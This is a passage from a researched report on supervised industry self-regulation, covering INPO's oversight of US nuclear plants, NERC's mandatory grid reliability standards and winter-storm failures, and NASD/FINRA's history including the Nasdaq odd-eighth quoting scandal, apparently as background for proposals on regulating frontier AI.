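After the shutdown the company asked INPO to form a panel of industry advisers, then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. In August Pate told a committee of the company's directors that improvements were unlikely to last. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again. The company at first refused to let INPO see its investigation, and agreed in December only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

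On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the chairman of the directors' committee. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and said that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to show the letter to every director, NEIL, the plant's other owners and senior NRC officials. Some of those readers could dismiss an executive, refuse insurance or keep a reactor shut, which INPO could not do.

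Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January and accepted management's responsibility. He resigned on 3 February, according to testimony by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). In 1989 the NRC voted to let the plant restart. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the shutdown had by then cost the company about $250 million.

The timing suggests that Pate's letter pushed Austin out, but the NRC had also rejected the company's attempt to blame the operators. INPO's private warnings had achieved little while the plant was running, and had far more effect once the NRC had closed it and the shutdown was costing the company money every month.

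### The part that became law

Place told Gallier that accreditation of training is the only INPO activity directly tied to NRC regulation. The accreditation program began in 1983. INPO reviews a utility's courses for operators, technicians and other staff, and a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to approve them. The board draws on a pool of 16 to 24 people, some of them nominated by the NRC. A panel of five makes each decision, and three of its members come from outside the nuclear utilities. Approval lasts six years.

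In January 1983 Congress gave the NRC a year to issue regulations or "other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on training. When the agency's staff drafted a rule, the industry fought it, arguing that companies would aim for the legal minimum instead of trying to exceed it. According to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*, a history of the rule, INPO's retiring president Eugene Wilkinson warned that the rule would halt most of the accreditation work. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky, however, took the industry's lobbying over a related requirement, on operators' experience, as a sign that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members."

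The NRC largely gave way. In March 1985 it published a policy statement that endorsed INPO's scheme and put off any rule for at least two years. The statement listed five elements of acceptable training but did not require them. Pate promised public embarrassment for utilities that missed INPO's deadlines. In 1988 the NRC judged the arrangement a success and renewed it.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the NRC. In *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1990), the D.C. Circuit ruled that Congress had ordered the NRC to set criteria that training programmes must meet. Congress had allowed "guidance" instead of regulations, but either one had to establish requirements, and a statement that merely encouraged good training did not, regardless of the quality of INPO's work.

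The ruling could easily have pushed INPO aside. The NRC staff's next draft was so detailed that the commissioners rejected it as a threat to programmes that were already working. They told the staff to cover the same jobs as the industry's scheme and to require a "systems approach to training". A plant using this approach analyses each job, derives learning objectives from the analysis, builds the course around them, tests the trainees and revises the course according to how they later perform at work. The final rule appeared in April 1993, and the NRC accepts INPO accreditation as a way to comply with it.

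The law therefore requires systematic training, but it does not require accreditation or INPO membership. If the board withdraws a plant's accreditation, the NRC asks why and may conclude that the plant still complies, because the board judges courses against a higher standard than the law sets. Codification also made this part of INPO's work more public. In 1991 INPO's training arm let the NRC put the accreditation criteria in a public reading room. The National Academy for Nuclear Training's *The Process for Accreditation of Training in the Nuclear Power Industry* (1993) is also in the NRC's public files.

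The NRC has handled maintenance in a similar way. A 1991 rule requires plants to set goals for important equipment and check whether their maintenance meets them. In 1993 the agency endorsed guidance from an industry group, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, as an acceptable way to follow the rule. The NRC has since accepted cybersecurity guidance from the council's successor, the Nuclear Energy Institute. Neither document came from INPO, whose performance objectives, plant evaluations and ratings have never become legal requirements. Most of that INPO material remains confidential.

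### Secrecy and candour

INPO considers confidentiality necessary for its work. Its officials told GAO that plant staff would speak less openly if outsiders could read the reports, and that a utility that had to answer to the public for each criticism would become defensive and concentrate on meeting the rules.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, challenged this secrecy in 1984. It asked the NRC for INPO's reports on malfunctions and other events at plants. INPO had given the agency these reports on condition that it keep them private. The NRC refused, and the case lasted eight years. In 1987 an appeals panel pointed out that the NRC might not lose the information if INPO stopped volunteering it, because the agency could force the utilities to hand the reports over. In 1991 another panel asked for testimony from ordinary plant workers on whether confidentiality affected their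 willingness to talk.

The full D.C. Circuit then set that decision aside. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), it held by seven votes to four that commercial information given voluntarily to the government is confidential if the provider would not normally publish it. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, according to the Department of Justice's *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4* (1993).

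Under the new test, the workers' testimony no longer mattered, so INPO won without having to prove that confidentiality makes people candid. The idea is plausible, since an operator may well admit a mistake to a colleague from another plant but not to a newspaper. Yet confidentiality did not make Philadelphia Electric candid, since the company resisted showing its investigation even to INPO.

Secrecy also leaves the public less informed. The NRC normally publishes a notice when a problem at one plant could affect others, and it was issuing about 90 a year when GAO reviewed this. In about 12 cases over two years, it issued none because INPO had already warned the industry. One case involved faulty settings on pressure-relief valves at three plants. Operators knew about the problem, but people living near other plants with the same valves had no NRC notice. GAO recommended that the NRC publish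 its notices whether or not INPO had sent a warning.

### Better performance and its rival explanations

American reactors run far better than they did when INPO began. According to federal energy statistics, they produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000, and they have stayed near 90 per cent since. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which track safety more closely than output does, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s.

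It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Economists could compare chemical companies inside Responsible Care with those outside it, but every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO. Outside researchers also can't see INPO's ratings, so they can't check whether a bad rating leads to improvement.

In the same years, following Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered the same plants to add new safety equipment, make their control rooms clearer and improve their emergency procedures. Owners also closed several troubled reactors in the 1990s, which raised the industry's average performance without improving any plant.

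Another explanation is competition. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012), studied reactors that regulated utilities sold to companies in competitive electricity markets. It found that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership were associated with a 10 per cent increase in operating performance, mainly because the reactors spent less time out of service. A regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers, while a company in a competitive market loses revenue whenever a reactor is idle.

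Most of those sales took place from 1999 onwards, after average output had risen by about 30 percentage points. Deregulation therefore can't account for most of the improvement, although some owners may have prepared for competition in advance. The main candidates for the earlier gains are INPO, the NRC and growing experience, and the available evidence doesn't separate their effects. INPO probably contributed, since it spread lessons between plants that had previously learned alone, but nobody has produced a credible estimate of how much.

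High output is also an imperfect sign of safety. A well-maintained reactor breaks down less often, but an owner can keep a reactor running by postponing an inspection.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its cooling water. The owner, FirstEnergy, had failed for years to clean and inspect the lid properly. In late 2001 the NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but it then let the plant run until February.

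FirstEnergy, INPO and the NRC had all failed. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, sees the case as a failure of INPO's enforcement in particular. INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that drops below the legal minimum must already have dropped below INPO's. Successful enforcement would have corrected the decline before that point. He makes the same argument about a shutdown of more than a year at the D. C. Cook plant in Michigan and about troubles at Palo Verde in Arizona. The logic is sound, but he considers only INPO's failures. The public seldom hears about it when INPO persuades a company to fix a problem in time.

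An earlier failure at Davis-Besse had shown what such reviews can miss. In the mid-1980s, equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplies water to the plant's steam generators. An NRC team had examined the plant's management in the summer of 1984, in an inspection similar to INPO's, and had not seen the danger. After the failure, the NRC began to examine individual safety systems in depth, from design to testing. Responsible Care's certification audits had a similar weakness.

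### WANO and the new reactor companies

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) took the INPO model abroad after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Its more than 120 members operate over 430 reactors. Like INPO, it sends teams of peers to inspect plants. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre and now evaluates US plants through WANO reviews under shared standards.

WANO is nevertheless the weaker body. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when three of its reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011. The two organisations inspect plants in much the same way, so the difference probably lies in how much pressure operators face to act on the findings. American operators face one regulator and share one mutual insurer, while WANO's members answer to many governments, some of them hostile to each other. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre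 to its Paris one. US export controls have also limited what INPO can share abroad. WANO also has fewer resources, and Place told Gallier that INPO has only recently been helping it adopt continuous monitoring.

Startups designing small reactors could make it harder for INPO to maintain universal membership in the United States. They compete for investors, so they have reasons to guard information that the old monopolies shared freely. INPO is drawing up non-disclosure agreements with some of them, but has had little contact with others, especially the makers of very small reactors. An accident at one of their plants would still damage the whole industry. Companies that seek an ordinary NRC licence will have to meet the training rule. Others plan to build under a Department of Energy pilot programme, and as of January 2026 INPO had not settled its role in that programme.

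## Reliability standards for the North American power grid

Shared transmission lines join most of the United States and Canada into a few large electrical systems, so a fault on one company's line can black out another company's customers within minutes. Utilities wrote common operating rules in the 1960s and followed them voluntarily for about forty years. The body that maintains those rules, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), has been able to enforce them in the United States since 2007. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, supervises NERC. Most of the electricity industry's rulebook became law, whereas in nuclear power only the training scheme became closely tied to regulation.

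### Voluntary rules and competitive markets

On 9 November 1965 a blackout cut off 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A bill introduced in Congress in 1967 would have created a council on power coordination. It failed, but the threat of it encouraged utilities to set up the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC), with nine regional organisations under it, on 1 June 1968. NERC's *Milestones*, a chronology of the standards, also records a 1977 blackout in New York City, after which Congress let the federal government propose voluntary standards of its own, though the government never did.

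Peer pressure worked fairly well while utilities were regional monopolies, for much the same reasons it worked among nuclear operators. In the 1990s Congress and FERC opened the transmission lines to independent generators and traders. Neighbouring utilities became competitors with less reason to share information about their plants, and a company that spent heavily on reliability could lose business to one that did not. Some of the new companies had never taken part in the old cooperative arrangements. Long-distance trading also put more strain on lines that utilities had built mainly for local supply and mutual help in emergencies.

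NERC's board declared in 1992 that following the rules should be mandatory, but it had no power to enforce them. After two large blackouts in the West in 1996, some western utilities signed contracts agreeing to pay fines if they broke certain standards, which made those standards binding, but only on the companies that signed. In 1997 a Department of Energy task force and an independent panel appointed by NERC both concluded that a competitive market needed enforceable rules, and recommended a self-regulatory organisation backed by federal law. Congress authorised one in 2005.

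### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room had failed, and the operators had not noticed. Over about half an hour, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut off. Their load moved to other lines, which overloaded, and the failure spread across the US north-east and midwest and into Ontario, cutting power to fifty million people.

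NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said at the time that either someone had broken the rules or the rules were wrong, according to ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*. Investigators found that FirstEnergy had violated several NERC rules, including one that required operators to return the system to a secure condition within 30 minutes of losing an important line. They also found that other rules were too vague for anyone to say whether a company had complied. NERC could not fine FirstEnergy for these violations.

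Ontario made NERC's rules mandatory in May 2002, fifteen months before the blackout, but still lost power because the failure spread from across the border. Enforcing the rules in one place gave limited protection while a neighbour could still ignore them.

In April 2004 a joint US-Canadian task force called mandatory, enforceable standards its most important recommendation. Congress adopted the recommendation in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005. NERC had already rewritten its policies and guides as 90 measurable standards, which its board adopted in February 2005. Many of the old texts had mixed requirements with suggestions, which are hard to audit. Compliance was still voluntary, but the industry had standards ready when the law passed. FERC certified NERC as the national reliability organisation on 20 July 2006.

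### What FERC approved and what it held back

NERC filed 102 standards with FERC in April 2006, and later additions brought the total to 107. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) made those 83 enforceable but required significant improvements to 56 of them.

FERC neither approved nor rejected the other 24 standards. These were mostly "fill-in-the-blank" standards, which told regional organisations to write their own criteria. A standard might, for example, require a company to follow its region's procedure without setting out the procedure. FERC wanted to see the missing text before making it mandatory, and asked companies to keep complying voluntarily in the meantime.

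The 83 approved standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007, before NERC had repaired all of them. If FERC had waited for the repairs, the grid would have had voluntary rules for longer. Utilities already had years of experience with most of the requirements, so the main change in June was that companies could be penalized for ignoring them.

### NERC drafts and FERC reviews

The statute binds every user, owner and operator of the bulk-power system, the high-voltage network and the power plants needed to keep it stable. It does not cover local distribution lines, and it does not let NERC or FERC order the construction of power plants or transmission lines. NERC is a private corporation, but the law requires it to be independent of the companies it regulates and to give interested parties a fair part in writing standards.

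Under NERC's long-standing procedure, a team made up mostly of industry experts drafts a standard and publishes it for comment. Registered voters in ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies, then vote on the draft. At least three quarters of the ballot pool must respond. Segment *s* casts *y*<sub>s</sub> votes in favour and *n*<sub>s</sub> against, and has weight *w*<sub>s</sub>. The draft passes if

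Σ *w*<sub>s</sub> *y*<sub>s</sub> / (*y*<sub>s</sub> + *n*<sub>s</sub>) ≥ ⅔ Σ *w*<sub>s</sub>

A segment with ten or more voters has a weight of 1, and a smaller one has a weight of 0.1 per voter. Two hundred generating companies therefore have the same weight as ten large customers. This prevents the largest segment from outvoting everyone else. But six of the ten segments consist of companies in the power business, so the companies that must obey a standard can usually block it.

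Once NERC's board adopts a standard, FERC may approve it or send it back. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on questions of competition. FERC can also order NERC to submit a standard on "a specific matter", but it can't write the standard itself. The SEC has more power over the bodies it oversees, because it can amend their rules.

In July 2016, FERC gave NERC one year to write a standard addressing the risk that attackers might reach the grid through equipment and software that utilities bought from suppliers, according to Troutman Energy Report. FERC left NERC to decide how utilities should manage their suppliers.

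The same statute lets FERC take any necessary or appropriate action against NERC to secure compliance with such an order. Thomas (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, that FERC "cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response." FERC could punish NERC for refusing to act or keep rejecting poor drafts, but it would still depend on NERC for an acceptable text.

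Under this arrangement, people who run power systems still draft the standards. It also suits a grid that crosses a border, because Canadian provinces might be reluctant to adopt rules written by a US agency. The statute requires NERC to seek recognition in Canada and Mexico.

### Audits and fines

NERC delegates most compliance checking to six regional bodies (there were eight in 2007), which audit companies and investigate suspected violations. Companies can't escape this oversight by resigning from NERC. Electricity users ultimately pay for it through charges.

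When the standards became enforceable, the maximum fine was $1 million a day for each violation. Inflation adjustments have since raised it above $1.5 million. A fine must reasonably reflect the seriousness of the violation and the company's efforts to correct it. NERC must first offer a hearing and file the record with FERC, and the fine can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after the filing. FERC can uphold, change or cancel the fine, and can also bring its own cases.

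Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout, but penalties of that size are rare. Most violations are minor, and NERC closes many of them without a fine once the company fixes the problem. By comparison, a chemical company that neglected Responsible Care in the 1990s risked, at worst, losing its trade association membership.

### Preparing power plants for winter

Mandatory standards only help with dangers they cover, and until 2023 none specifically required power plants to prepare for freezing weather. In February 2011 a cold spell in Texas and the Southwest froze pipes and instruments at many plants. More than 200 generating units in Texas failed, cut their output or could not start, and the grid operator had to impose rolling blackouts to prevent a wider collapse.

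After a joint investigation, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that plant owners insulate and heat exposed equipment, inspect it before each winter and train their workers. Texas regulators had given similar advice after a freeze in 1989, but many plants had not followed it. NERC then issued guidance on winter preparation, which was also voluntary.

Owners had some reason to follow the advice, because a plant that keeps running in a freeze can sell its electricity at very high prices. But severe freezes were rare, while insulation and maintenance cost money every year. When a plant froze, its owner lost sales, but most of the harm fell on the people left without heat.

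In testimony to a House subcommittee, Goggin (2026) cites official reports that identified widespread failures of gas-fired plants as the main cause of reliability problems in 2014, 2018, 2021 and 2022. After the 2018 problems, FERC and NERC staff proposed a mandatory standard. NERC began work on it in 2019 and had not finished when Winter Storm Uri reached Texas in February 2021.

Winter Storm Uri made 61,305 megawatts of generation unavailable across Texas and the south-central states. Operators cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand, and the Texas grid came within minutes of a complete collapse. More than five million customers lost power. Crooks, of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts the estimated death toll at more than 700. The official Texas count of 246 is probably too low, because death certificates often omit cold or a power cut.

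In their final report, investigators stressed that electric and gas companies had failed to prepare for cold, according to RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Release Final Texas Storm Report*. Ten years after the first joint recommendations, they found 26 generating units in Texas and 49 in the neighbouring Southwest Power Pool with no winter plan. Although the weather was extreme, about four fifths of the failures caused by freezing happened at temperatures within the units' design specifications.

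FERC approved the first cold-weather standards in August 2021, and they took effect in April 2023. They required owners of generating units to have a winter plan, train staff and tell grid operators how cold a unit could get before it might fail. A stronger standard followed in October 2024. Owners must now calculate an extreme cold temperature for each site, set so that only 0.2 per cent of winter hours since 2000 have been colder, or about four hours in a typical winter. The unit must be able to run at that temperature, or the owner must draw up a plan to correct the problem.

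The standard allows an exception where protection is impracticable. FERC thought the first version of this exception was too loose and ordered NERC to tighten it. NERC's revision took effect in October 2025. Power Magazine describes these standards as part of a wider set of winter requirements that federal, regional and state bodies have added since Uri.

The standards still leave a large gap, because NERC has no authority over gas wells and pipelines. Fuel shortages, which insulating a plant can't prevent, were the second most common cause of plant failures during Winter Storm Uri.

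### Evidence on reliability

The winter storms since 2021 provide a rough test. FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025) compared three of these periods.

| Event | Generation unavailable (MW) | Demand cut off (MW) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uri, February 2021 | 61,305 | 23,418 |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 90,500 | 5,400 |
| January 2025 storms | 71,022 | 0 |

The standards can't explain all of the large fall in the last column. Most of it came between Uri and Elliott, before the first cold-weather standard took effect. The storms also hit different areas and lasted for different lengths of time. In January 2025, freezing temperatures did not last as long as during Uri or arrive as suddenly as during Elliott. More generation was unavailable that month than during Uri, although across a much larger area. Operators avoided blackouts partly by ordering extra plants to be ready in advance.

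Winter Storm Fern was another test in January 2026. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had no systemwide outages and did not declare an emergency. Its *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) lists mandatory weatherisation and inspections among its preparations. But Texas had passed its own weatherisation law after Uri, so its plants faced both state and federal rules.

FERC and NERC found no significant disruptions across the country during that winter's storms. They gave some of the credit to the cold-weather standards, along with earlier commitments by generators and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy that made more power available. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that the storms had still brought the system "close to the edge". The new rules probably helped, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the other measures. FERC and NERC were also judging the results of their own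 programme.

The effect of mandatory standards as a whole is even harder to measure. As with INPO, there are no companies outside the system for comparison, at least in the contiguous United States. Ordinary outage statistics don't help much either, because most interruptions start on local lines that the standards don't cover.

No uncontrolled cascade on the scale of the 2003 blackout has occurred in North America since 2007. Such events were already rare, so their absence is only weak evidence of progress. There was also a smaller cascade in September 2011, which cut power to about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and northern Mexico. A more direct sign of progress is that trees growing into major transmission lines, which set off the 2003 blackout, now seldom cause outages. The standards require companies to keep trees clear of these lines, and auditors can easily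 check this.

Robb (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of James B. Robb* that many measures of grid operation were improving, but the risk of serious shortages was rising because demand was growing faster than supply. NERC's standards can require companies to run and protect their equipment properly, but they can't require anyone to build more of it.

### Slow drafting

NERC's record gives little support to Thomas's view that self-regulation is faster because industry experts can write rules more quickly than a government agency. The supply-chain standard that FERC ordered in July 2016 did not become enforceable until October 2020. NERC took about a year to draft it, FERC took another year to review it, and companies then had time to prepare.

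Ballots can add to the delay. NERC's board has a special procedure for cases where voters repeatedly reject a standard that FERC has ordered. The board used it in August 2024, after drafts of a rule on how solar farms, wind farms and batteries should behave during grid disturbances failed to win enough votes. A revised draft passed that autumn. In 2025 NERC appointed a task force to redesign the whole process.

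Thomas suggests that a supervisor should be able to write its own rule when the industry body fails to respond adequately. Members would then have less reason to hold out in a ballot, but this power alone would not have solved the winter problem. Drafting the first cold-weather standard took about two years. The much longer delay came before 2019, while NERC and FERC relied on advice that many owners ignored. FERC could have ordered a standard at any time since 2005 but did not do so for winter preparation until after Uri.

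Large data centres now pose a problem that the older standards did not anticipate. In July 2024 a fault on a line in northern Virginia led about 60 of them to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand. A sudden loss of demand can destabilise a grid much as a sudden loss of generation can. Two years later FERC set a fast timetable for addressing the risks that data centres pose to reliability (Marshall and Tamborrino, 2026, *FERC sets speedy timeline to address data centers’ risks to grid reliability*).

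## Self-regulation of US securities dealers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit corporation that regulates the firms Americans use to buy and sell shares and bonds. It writes rules for these firms, inspects them, fines them and can expel them, which usually puts them out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for the securities markets, supervises FINRA. Congress authorised this arrangement in 1938, long before it created a similar one for the electric grid, so securities dealers offer an unusually long record of self-regulation under a government supervisor. Several proposals for a frontier AI regulator are modelled on FINRA.

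### From a New Deal code to the Maloney Act

Investment houses formed a national trade association in 1912 to raise standards in their business. It could not enforce them, and many members preferred it that way, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. The Great Depression changed some of their minds. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, each industry could draft a code of fair competition, which became legally binding once the government approved it.

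Dealers in the "over-the-counter" market, outside the stock exchanges, had been losing business to unscrupulous newcomers and to rivals who gave secret rebates. The SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation* records that about 2,200 of them approved a code and only 44 objected. The committee that ran the code set examinations for salesmen, and its regional officials worked to stop dealers from offering discounts. The code therefore protected investors from fraud and dealers from price competition, and this combination caused serious trouble sixty years later.

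In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act in *Schechter Poultry*, partly because it held that Congress could not give its lawmaking power to trade associations. Government officials asked the SEC to enforce the dealers' code itself, but the agency preferred an independent industry body. The code committee stayed together as a voluntary conference, and by October 1937 it had agreed with the SEC on conduct rules.

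The conference could not enforce those rules, so the SEC drafted most of a bill, which Senator Francis Maloney introduced in January 1938. The dealers bargained over the wording, trying, for example, to limit punishment to firms that had "willfully violated" a rule. They had considerable leverage because the SEC lacked detailed information about over-the-counter practices, as its own trading division admitted. SEC Commissioner George Mathews later told investment bankers that four years of consultation lay behind the law. The industry's expertise was a good reason to let it regulate itself, but it also helped the industry shape the terms.

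The Maloney Act, which became law in June 1938, allowed associations of securities dealers to register with the SEC and discipline their members. Small firms feared that "large Eastern houses" would dominate a national body and considered forming regional ones, so the SEC insisted on new elections of officers. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered on 7 August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year. The Act's framers had expected several such associations, but NASD was the only one for 36 years.

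Membership was voluntary at first. To discourage free riders, the Act let NASD forbid its members to give outside dealers better terms than they gave the general public. A dealer outside NASD could therefore lose the trade discounts that made it profitable to buy from other dealers. About a thousand of the 5,785 registered firms were still outside in 1962. Congress made membership compulsory for almost all registered firms in 1983. In 2007 NASD took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of its member firms and changed its name to FINRA.

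### How supervised self-regulation works

FINRA is funded by its member firms, so its budget does not depend on Congress. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

FINRA's staff draft a rule and the board approves it. FINRA then files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether it may take effect. Unlike FERC, the SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules on its own initiative, although Thomas says it rarely edits them.

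FINRA's examiners inspect member firms and investigate suspected violations. If a firm contests a charge, a hearing officer employed by FINRA decides the case with two panellists from the industry. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

A firm's owner can't avoid this system by not registering with FINRA. Eric Smith, the founder of Consulting Services Support Corporation, argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument in June 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

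### The shotgun behind the door

William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Maloney Act passed, wanted the exchanges to lead and the government to play a residual role. He compared federal power to a loaded shotgun "behind the door" that he hoped nobody would ever need to fire. The Maloney Act applied the same idea to over-the-counter dealers.

By 1963 the SEC had reason to doubt that this was enough. Its staff's *Special Study of the Securities Markets* found that some dealers refused to trade at their quoted prices and shared information about customers' orders, and that committees of members were setting wide gaps between buying and selling prices. The study warned that competition among dealers might be partly illusory.

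In 1975, Congress gave the SEC more power over the self-regulators. More of their rules and disciplinary decisions now required federal approval or review, and the SEC gained more power to change those rules, issue its own and enforce the law directly. It also pressured the private bodies informally. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the result as the "federalization" of self-regulation. The private bodies still do most of the daily work, but the SEC increasingly decides what the rules are and how those bodies may use their authority.

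These powers were of little use against misconduct that neither regulator investigated. The worst known failure of securities self-regulation became public almost twenty years after the 1975 amendments.

### The missing eighths

NASD had founded the Nasdaq stock market in 1971, and in the early 1990s it both owned the market and policed it. Trading on Nasdaq depended on market makers, dealers who stand ready to buy a share at one price (the bid) and sell it at a higher one (the ask). Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar. What mattered to customers was the inside spread, the gap between the lowest ask and the highest bid from any dealer:

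*s* = min(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub>) − max(*b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>n</sub>)

where *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> are the ask and bid of dealer *i*. Suppose three dealers quote as follows.

| Dealer | Bid | Ask |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | $20 | $20¾ |
| B | $20¼ | $21 |
| C | $20½ | $21¼ |

The best bid is $20½ and the best ask is $20¾, so the inside spread is 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250. If one dealer raised its bid to $20⅝, the loss would fall to $125. But if every dealer avoids odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞), every price is a multiple of 25 cents, and the inside spread cannot be narrower than that.

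Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. Odd-eighth quotes were almost entirely missing for 70 of them, including Apple. If dealers had used all eighths equally, about half of the quotes would have been in odd eighths. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading activity or other usual influences on spreads, and they raised the possibility that dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

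Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the second day, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to use odd eighths much more often, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that virtually all dealers in Apple and Microsoft had changed together. The news reports may not have been the only cause, because NASD officials had met market makers at the offices of the investment bank Bear Stearns on 24 May. Still, such a large fall within days is hard to explain if the old spreads simply reflected dealers' costs.

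The SEC opened a formal inquiry that autumn, and its staff obtained thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines. The report, SEC (1996), described an unwritten rule that traders called an "ethic" or a "tradition". Under this rule, a dealer whose own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart was supposed to quote only in even eighths. Quotes in more than 3,200 stocks, over 80 per cent of the domestic stocks in Nasdaq's main tier, fitted the convention. Two thirds of the 100 most active stocks had dealer spreads of 75 cents or more, and in those stocks odd eighths made up less than 1.6 per cent of quotes.

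Dealers had a strong reason to discipline one another. A market maker normally filled its customers' orders itself and gave them the best price on the screen, even if another dealer had posted it. One dealer's better quote therefore cut the profits of all the others. Traders who broke the convention received harassing telephone calls, and some colleagues refused to trade with them. One trader said he had complied as a junior because he "wanted to be accepted". This peer pressure raised costs for customers, whereas nuclear executives used similar pressure to make badly run plants safer.

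*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek, 1996) offered an innocent explanation based on preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer whether or not it is quoting the best price. A dealer then gains little by improving its quote, because doing so may not attract more orders. Godek found that the economic characteristics of each share could explain which price fractions dealers used, and that the pattern was stable over time.

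Preference trading probably weakened competition, and the SEC noted that it reduced the incentive to improve quotes, but it does not explain why dealers needed to harass anyone. The SEC also examined quotes on Instinet, a private trading system that the public could not see. There, the same market makers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same shares. About 85 per cent of their Instinet quotes were better than the best public price on Nasdaq. They were evidently willing to trade at finer prices when this did not lower the profit on their customers' orders.

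The Justice Department brought a price-fixing case against dealers in July 1996 and found no evidence that all of them had met and expressly agreed. The SEC agreed, but considered the convention harmful regardless of how it began.

### What NASD knew

NASD knew about the convention before two outside economists reported it. Its Trading Committee discussed the subject on 27 June 1990, after the New York Stock Exchange had told a Nasdaq company that Nasdaq's spreads were wider than the exchange's. One member described the "ethic" of not narrowing spreads, and two others said that anyone who tried would get telephone calls. The committee decided that the practice was an "internal" matter for a traders' trade association. NASD staff, including lawyers and market surveillance officials, attended the meeting.

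In 1992 a senior NASD executive wrote a memorandum noting the absence of odd-eighth quotes and the pressure on dealers who narrowed their spreads. The executive recommended protecting these dealers from harassment. NASD's top managers received the memorandum but did not investigate.

The SEC blamed the market makers' influence over NASD. NASD's by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on the board, and the Trading Committee, which developed rules for Nasdaq, consisted mainly of market makers. Local committees of members decided whom to charge, judged the cases and approved or rejected new firms. Because NASD also owned Nasdaq, its officials treated wide spreads as a commercial disadvantage against the New York exchange instead of a possible violation.

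NASD was also lax in enforcing other rules, including those that required dealers to report each trade within 90 seconds and to trade at their own quotes. Dealers reported at least 3.6 per cent of Nasdaq trades late between February and December 1994, compared with 0.09 per cent on the New York Stock Exchange. NASD paid more attention to firms that used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders, and market makers disliked some of those firms.

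On 8 August 1996 the SEC announced that it had censured NASD, which accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. NASD committed to spending an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance, inspection and enforcement. It had already separated its regulatory work from running Nasdaq, largely on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman, and given non-industry members a majority on its main board. The public majority on FINRA's board continues that reform.

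The SEC also changed how the market worked, through rules that Nasdaq phased in from 20 January 1997. Nasdaq's public display now had to include the prices that market makers posted on private networks such as Instinet (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). Ordinary investors could then benefit from the finer prices that dealers had been offering one another. This reduced reliance on NASD's willingness to police its members, since a dealer could no longer offer a better price privately while keeping a wider spread in public.

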